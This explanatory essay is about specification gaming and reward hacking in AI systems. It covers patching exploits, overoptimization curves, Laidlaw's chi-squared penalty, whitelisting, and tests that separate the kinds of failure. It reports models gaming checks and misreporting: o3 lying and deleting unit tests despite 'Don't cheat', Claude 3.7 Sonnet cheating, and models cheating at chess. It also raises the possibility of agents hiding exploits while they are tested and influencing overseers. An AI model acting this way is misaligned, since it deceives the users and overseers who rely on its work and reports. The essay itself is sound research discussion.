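OpenAI's models found a new way to pass messages within days of a patch. BenchJack, which attacks benchmarks, found no more exploits on OSWorld after three rounds of repairs. Concluding from the first case that patching is futile, or from the second that it solves the problem, would mean generalizing from one kind of failure to all of them. People can make a similar mistake about motives when they infer what a model is trying to do from a graph or a broken rule.

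### "Models game specifications, so patching is futile"

It's hard to find anybody who argues outright that closing a loophole achieves nothing, so this is best treated as a possible error rather than a common one. The essay *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* comes fairly close, arguing that a large class of reward functions, including almost every one in the research literature, will eventually produce AI that pretends to be docile while looking for chances to do serious harm. But that is a forecast about where a whole method of training leads, and the essay doesn't claim that closing loopholes is useless. Arbital calls edge instantiation resistant to patches but "not ultimately unsolvable".

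The inference fails because gaming shows that a specification contains an error, but not how many other errors it contains or whether they have the same cause. The miscounted tickets were a single bug, and fixing it ended the gaming.

Repeated repairs can also reduce the problem without eliminating it. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on AI research agents, summarizes earlier work as finding that repeated rounds of human feedback reduce overoptimization, with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for this case that predicts the same pattern, with *k* rounds adding *bd* log *k* to the final score. Going from one round to two adds about 0.69*bd*, while going from ten to eleven adds about 0.10*bd*. The formula also implies that fresh reward models don't reduce the part of the error that behaves like plain noise, however many rounds there are.

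A patch leaves in place any other exploit with the same cause. How much the patch helps depends on which of those exploits the optimizer can reach and how bad they are.

### "We patched the exploits, so the problem is solved"

Arbital's article on edge instantiation criticizes this inference. It describes people who propose a goal for advanced AI, hear how it could lead to disaster, and respond by excluding that disaster. Such mistakes might not appear in early systems, or might appear only in a mild form that looks easy to patch. People who prefer to build first and fix problems as they arise would then "falsely believe" that they had dealt with them. The article doesn't name anyone who has drawn this conclusion, and its warning is about systems that didn't exist when it was written.

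The support desk example shows the flaw in this reasoning. Suppose the designers ban every known trick, inspect 300 of the agent's draft plans and find no new tricks. This is good evidence that fewer than 1% of its drafts contain one, because at a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. But suppose the company then has the agent write 100 drafts for each job and carry out the one with the highest score. If 1% of drafts contain a high-scoring trick, at least one such draft will be available in 63% of jobs. The inspection also provides almost no evidence about what the agent would do with a telephone, because none of the drafts could include a call.

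Some new options are less obvious than a telephone. Wahi gives the example of a change that lets a system read files. If the change mainly exposes an answer key, describing it as a short edit to the instructions would be inadequate. A team that logged it as a wording change might keep relying on test results from before the system could read those files.

The patches show that the designers have closed the exploits this system found with the tools and optimization pressure it had. The designers need to test again when the system, its tools or the optimization pressure changes.

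### "The curve shows that models look for loopholes"

People often use the language of cheating to describe overoptimization curves, in which V rises and then falls. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training with human feedback, presents the curve alongside examples of "gaming", such as wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) write in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that "the model exploits the proxy's limitations". Both sources use these words as ordinary shorthand, and neither bases an argument on what the model wants. But a reader could easily take the curve as evidence that the model is looking for loopholes.

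Khalaf and colleagues' own analysis shows why it isn't. They study methods such as best-of-n sampling, which don't change the model. They attribute the fall in V to the winner's curse, which is essentially the optimizer's curse under a name taken from auctions.

They also prove that, for a broad class of these methods, V has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Since a fall followed by a rise is also possible, a rise followed by a fall does not by itself show that a model has started looking for loopholes.

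*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has an even simpler example. Suppose a proposed change would make an AI system worse by an amount *e*, and the test of its effect has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of *e*. A procedure that accepts every change with a positive test result will accept this one about 16% of the time, even though it isn't looking for harmful changes. When it does, the test overstates the effect by 1.53*e* on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half of *e*.

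Independent, normally distributed noise can't make V fall on its own, so a fall suggests another cause, such as errors concentrated among bad answers or a reward model that fails on unusual answers. The fall is evidence that selection has reached a flaw, whether or not anything was searching for it.

The forum post *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* correctly cautions that best-of-n doesn't capture the dynamics of real training, and a trained model may well learn about its evaluator, as Beigi and colleagues' model did. But training can produce the same effect without a model that seeks loopholes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats training as a process that reweights possible answers by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means more pressure. In its example, the reward ranks two common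 answers correctly but is highest for a third, which is worse than both and starts with a probability of 2%. As λ shrinks, the probability of this third answer approaches 1.

So a model may be looking for loopholes, but showing that it is requires evidence other than the curve. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human control of AI, cites Gao and colleagues' result, then suggests that a capable optimizer's easiest way to get a high score may be to influence the people who define and enforce it. The paper states that this suggestion is its own inference, not their finding.

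### "It got round the rule, so it wants reward, or it is hostile"

The post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* uses the term "reward hacking" for an experiment in which language models cheated after researchers told them to beat a chess engine. In *steve2152's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to this use of the term. He was responding to people who described OpenAI's model o3 as reward hacking when it lied and cheated while working for users. Byrnes defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in training through strategies that the designers didn't want. The boat that circled in the lagoon fits this definition, but o3's behavior doesn't, because o3 was receiving no reward at that point.

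Byrnes gives the example of a customer called Harry, who asks o3 to debug some code and adds "Don't cheat." The model deletes the tests. Byrnes argues that this isn't specification gaming either, because the model did the opposite of what Harry specified.

A commenter replied that Anthropic itself attributes similar cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reward hacking during training. This made Byrnes more sympathetic to the claim that reward hacking in training causes o3 to cheat, but he still thought it wrong for a customer to say that o3 "reward-hacked by editing the unit tests". Two other commenters disagreed about how broadly to use the term. Rauno Arike suggested keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" for prompts as well. Kei defended the broader usage, arguing that it's useful to have a word for behaviour that scores well in an undesired way, whether or not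 the score was used in training.

The choice of words matters because the explanations imply different repairs. If o3's training rewarded cheating, OpenAI should fix the programs that graded the model's answers. But Byrnes also describes a possible training process that never rewarded cheating and still made the model ruthless about getting results, and better grading wouldn't fix that.

Even when a model exploits its training reward, reward may not be its goal. An AI that optimizes reward tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. An AI that games a specification has only found an unintended way to produce work that scores well. Suppose a company trains an agent using a count of closed tickets, then switches off the counter on Sundays and tells the agent. An agent that had only learned to close tickets would probably keep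 closing them on Sundays, whereas one whose goal was a high count would have no reason to. On other days, the second agent would prefer to edit the counter rather than work on tickets.

Almost all the cheating people have observed in language models is specification gaming. In one experiment, Anthropic tried to nudge a Claude model step by step towards editing its own reward function, and the model almost never did so. That doesn't rule out that some models care about reward. The forum post *models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit", and a model with either could cheat on the same test. The model's written reasoning may not show which it has, since a model that writes about getting a high reward may mean only that it wants to do the task well.

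Concluding that a model is hostile takes still more evidence. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward and enough optimization pressure can produce reward hacking in otherwise well-behaved models. Even lying can result from how answers are scored. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that if training gives zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", a model scores better by always answering, because it will sometimes be right.

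When a model gets round a rule, it's reasonable to suspect that something in its training or instructions favoured what it did. But researchers have to vary the reward and the task separately to find out what goal drives the model's behaviour.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

A remedy can also fail because it was meant for a different problem. Dharna and colleagues note that a flawed reward usually needs a new reward, while an environment full of bugs needs fixes to the environment, although the boundary between the two problems is fuzzy. Limiting optimization pressure leaves either flaw in place and is meant to keep the optimizer away from it.

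*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparing the optimized policy with a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. In his talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) explains the base policy as the behaviour the designers had in mind when they wrote the score, or the behaviour they collected data from. A score counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with V under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower V than the base policy.

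In their traffic simulation, for example, V is short journeys and U is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained on U learned to block the ramps onto a highway, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The ticket agent fits this definition too. As before, half of its drafts answer a few easy tickets, 49% solve the tickets and 1% close them all unanswered. If its base policy carries out a random draft, U and V have a correlation of 0.83, and V averages 39.2. The policy with the highest U closes every ticket unanswered, which gives a V of −20.

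Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much V changes when a policy moves away from the base policy:

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × (ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here r is the correlation, ΔU and ΔV are the changes in the averages, and σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy is from the base policy. It equals the ratio of how often the new policy takes each action to how often the base policy does, averaged over the actions the new policy takes, minus 1.

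For an agent that always solves tickets, χ² is about 1, and the formula guarantees that V rises by at least 9 points (it actually rises by 21). For an agent that always closes tickets unanswered, χ² is 99, and the right-hand side is far below zero. Designers can therefore train the agent to maximize the right-hand side instead of U. The resulting agent solves about 94% of tickets and closes about 6% unanswered. V rises from 39.2 to about 55.5, but the agent closes tickets unanswered almost six times as often as it did before training.

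Laidlaw and colleagues tested this approach in several simulations. These are the values of V, where higher is better:

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
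| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

In every case, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, while adding the χ² penalty did better. The usual penalty, which compares only the actions that the trained and base policies choose in each situation, didn't help with insulin dosing. Slightly smaller doses barely changed any one decision, but over time they took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty also compares how often each situation arises, so it penalized this drift.

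These results probably overstate how well every penalty works, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest V. Designers who can't measure V couldn't choose the strength this way. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty recovered only about a ninth of the possible improvement. A policy that has to resemble ordinary behaviour can't do much better than it if the best strategies are unusual.

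Staying close to the base policy also doesn't help if the flaw is part of ordinary behaviour. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, where the most common one is worthless but has the highest proxy score. Selecting for the proxy makes the results worse from the start. The correlation between U and V under the base policy is about −0.43, so the score isn't a proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Designers would do well to check this correlation before optimizing.

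Stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty for moving away. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty only made the gold score settle sooner, as if they had stopped training earlier. Knowing when to stop is difficult. Khalaf and colleagues have a method for finding the point where V peaks, but it needs some independent measurement of V.

Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the reward prevents heavy-tailed errors from defeating a KL penalty. But a cap doesn't make an optimizer choose moderate plans. In an example from Arbital, an agent accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of filling a cauldron. Flooding the workshop qualifies, as does pouring in four buckets and stopping, so the agent may choose the flood if any step in its planning favours it.

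### Learning what the patches have in common

A patch targets one exploit, however strong the optimization pressure, and doesn't change the reason that exploit scored well. Writing patches as strict constraints doesn't solve this. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a known gap into a simulated cleaning robot's reward to measure exactly how a constraint affects that gap. This is a good way to test a patch, but it can't show how well the patch would work against a gap nobody had planned.

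In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong proposed having the system learn what its patches are for. After bans on breaking white, blue, red and black vases, the cleaning robot should work out that it shouldn't break any vases. He hoped that an AI given a long list of rules such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings" might even infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether this could work, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

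One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. The reply was that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. If people give a reward by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may fit the evidence better than anything they meant to teach. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

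The ticket agent, for example, could learn the wrong rule. The designers have banned closing tickets unanswered, sending stock replies and merging tickets. They hope the agent will infer that it mustn't close a ticket without helping the customer, which would also rule out sending customers to the full mailbox or pressuring them by telephone. But the three bans are also consistent with the rule "write each customer an individual message before closing the ticket". An agent that learned this rule could send every customer a personal note with the address of the full mailbox.

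Unlike ordinary patches, learned patches can therefore cover many exploits that nobody has seen yet. But they don't change the score, which still rewards the agent for finding cases where the learned category differs from the one the designers meant.

### Allowing instead of forbidding

Arbital recommends whitelisting, which means limiting the AI to "conservative categories" of approved strategies and goals rather than letting it work in an expanding space of everything that nobody has banned.

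The ticket agent's list might allow it to answer from the company's help pages, give refunds of up to $20 and pass a ticket to a human colleague. When the company installs a telephone, the agent can't use it until somebody adds phone calls to the list. This directly addresses delayed rerouting, because new abilities no longer become new options automatically.

A list of permitted actions doesn't correct the score. An agent that still earns points for closed tickets may pass every ticket to a colleague or send irrelevant help pages. Each entry is also a written category, with the same sort of gaps as a written ban. The designers have fewer categories to check, but they have to check how the agent can combine the permitted actions.

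Whitelisting also excludes good strategies that nobody has thought of. A list of the moves that strong Go players would normally consider might well have left out AlphaGo's famous 37th move. This may matter little for a support desk, but it could keep an AI that is supposed to discover a vaccine from finding one.

### Three tests to tell the failures apart

Designers who see a high score and a bad result can learn more by changing one thing at a time. They can raise the optimization pressure, close one exploit, or add new options. They need a measure of V that is independent of U, and copies of the same system to compare.

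| Test | Overoptimization from scattered errors | A single bug | Nearest unblocked strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the pressure | V rises, then levels off or falls | V drops once the optimizer finds the bug | No particular prediction, since nothing is blocked |
| Close one exploit | Another overrated option wins, not especially similar | Honest work wins | A similar bad strategy wins |
| Add options | New options may be overrated too | No change, unless a new option has its own bug | A patched copy moves to a trick like the old one |

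The first two tests are also easy to calculate for Wahi's second proxy, which overrates the two rarest of the five outputs. With best-of-n sampling, V starts at 0.31, peaks at 0.68 with 8 samples, and falls to 0.35 with 64, which is overoptimization. If the designers keep 64 samples and ban the output with the highest score, V rises only to 0.45, because the other overrated output replaces it. If they ban both, V rises to 0.90.

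Somebody has to look at the two overrated outputs to tell whether the second was a nearest unblocked strategy, because the numbers alone aren't enough. If both are wrong answers in a confident tone, the designers should look for other confident wrong answers. If one is overconfident and the other exploits a spelling mistake in the grading program, they have no common cause to repair.

The test with new options needs two copies of the system, one with the patches and one without. Suppose both copies of the ticket agent get a telephone. The unpatched copy keeps closing tickets unanswered, because that scores 100 and pressing customers by phone to withdraw their tickets scores only 90. The patched copy starts making calls. Since only the patched copy makes them, the calls are rerouting. If they scored 110, both copies would make them, because the telephone would have introduced a better exploit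 regardless of the patches.

All three tests assume that the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. If an agent knew when it would be tested and saved its most effective exploit for later, the patches would seem to have worked. To catch this, the designers would also have to vary how much the agent can tell about when it is being tested.
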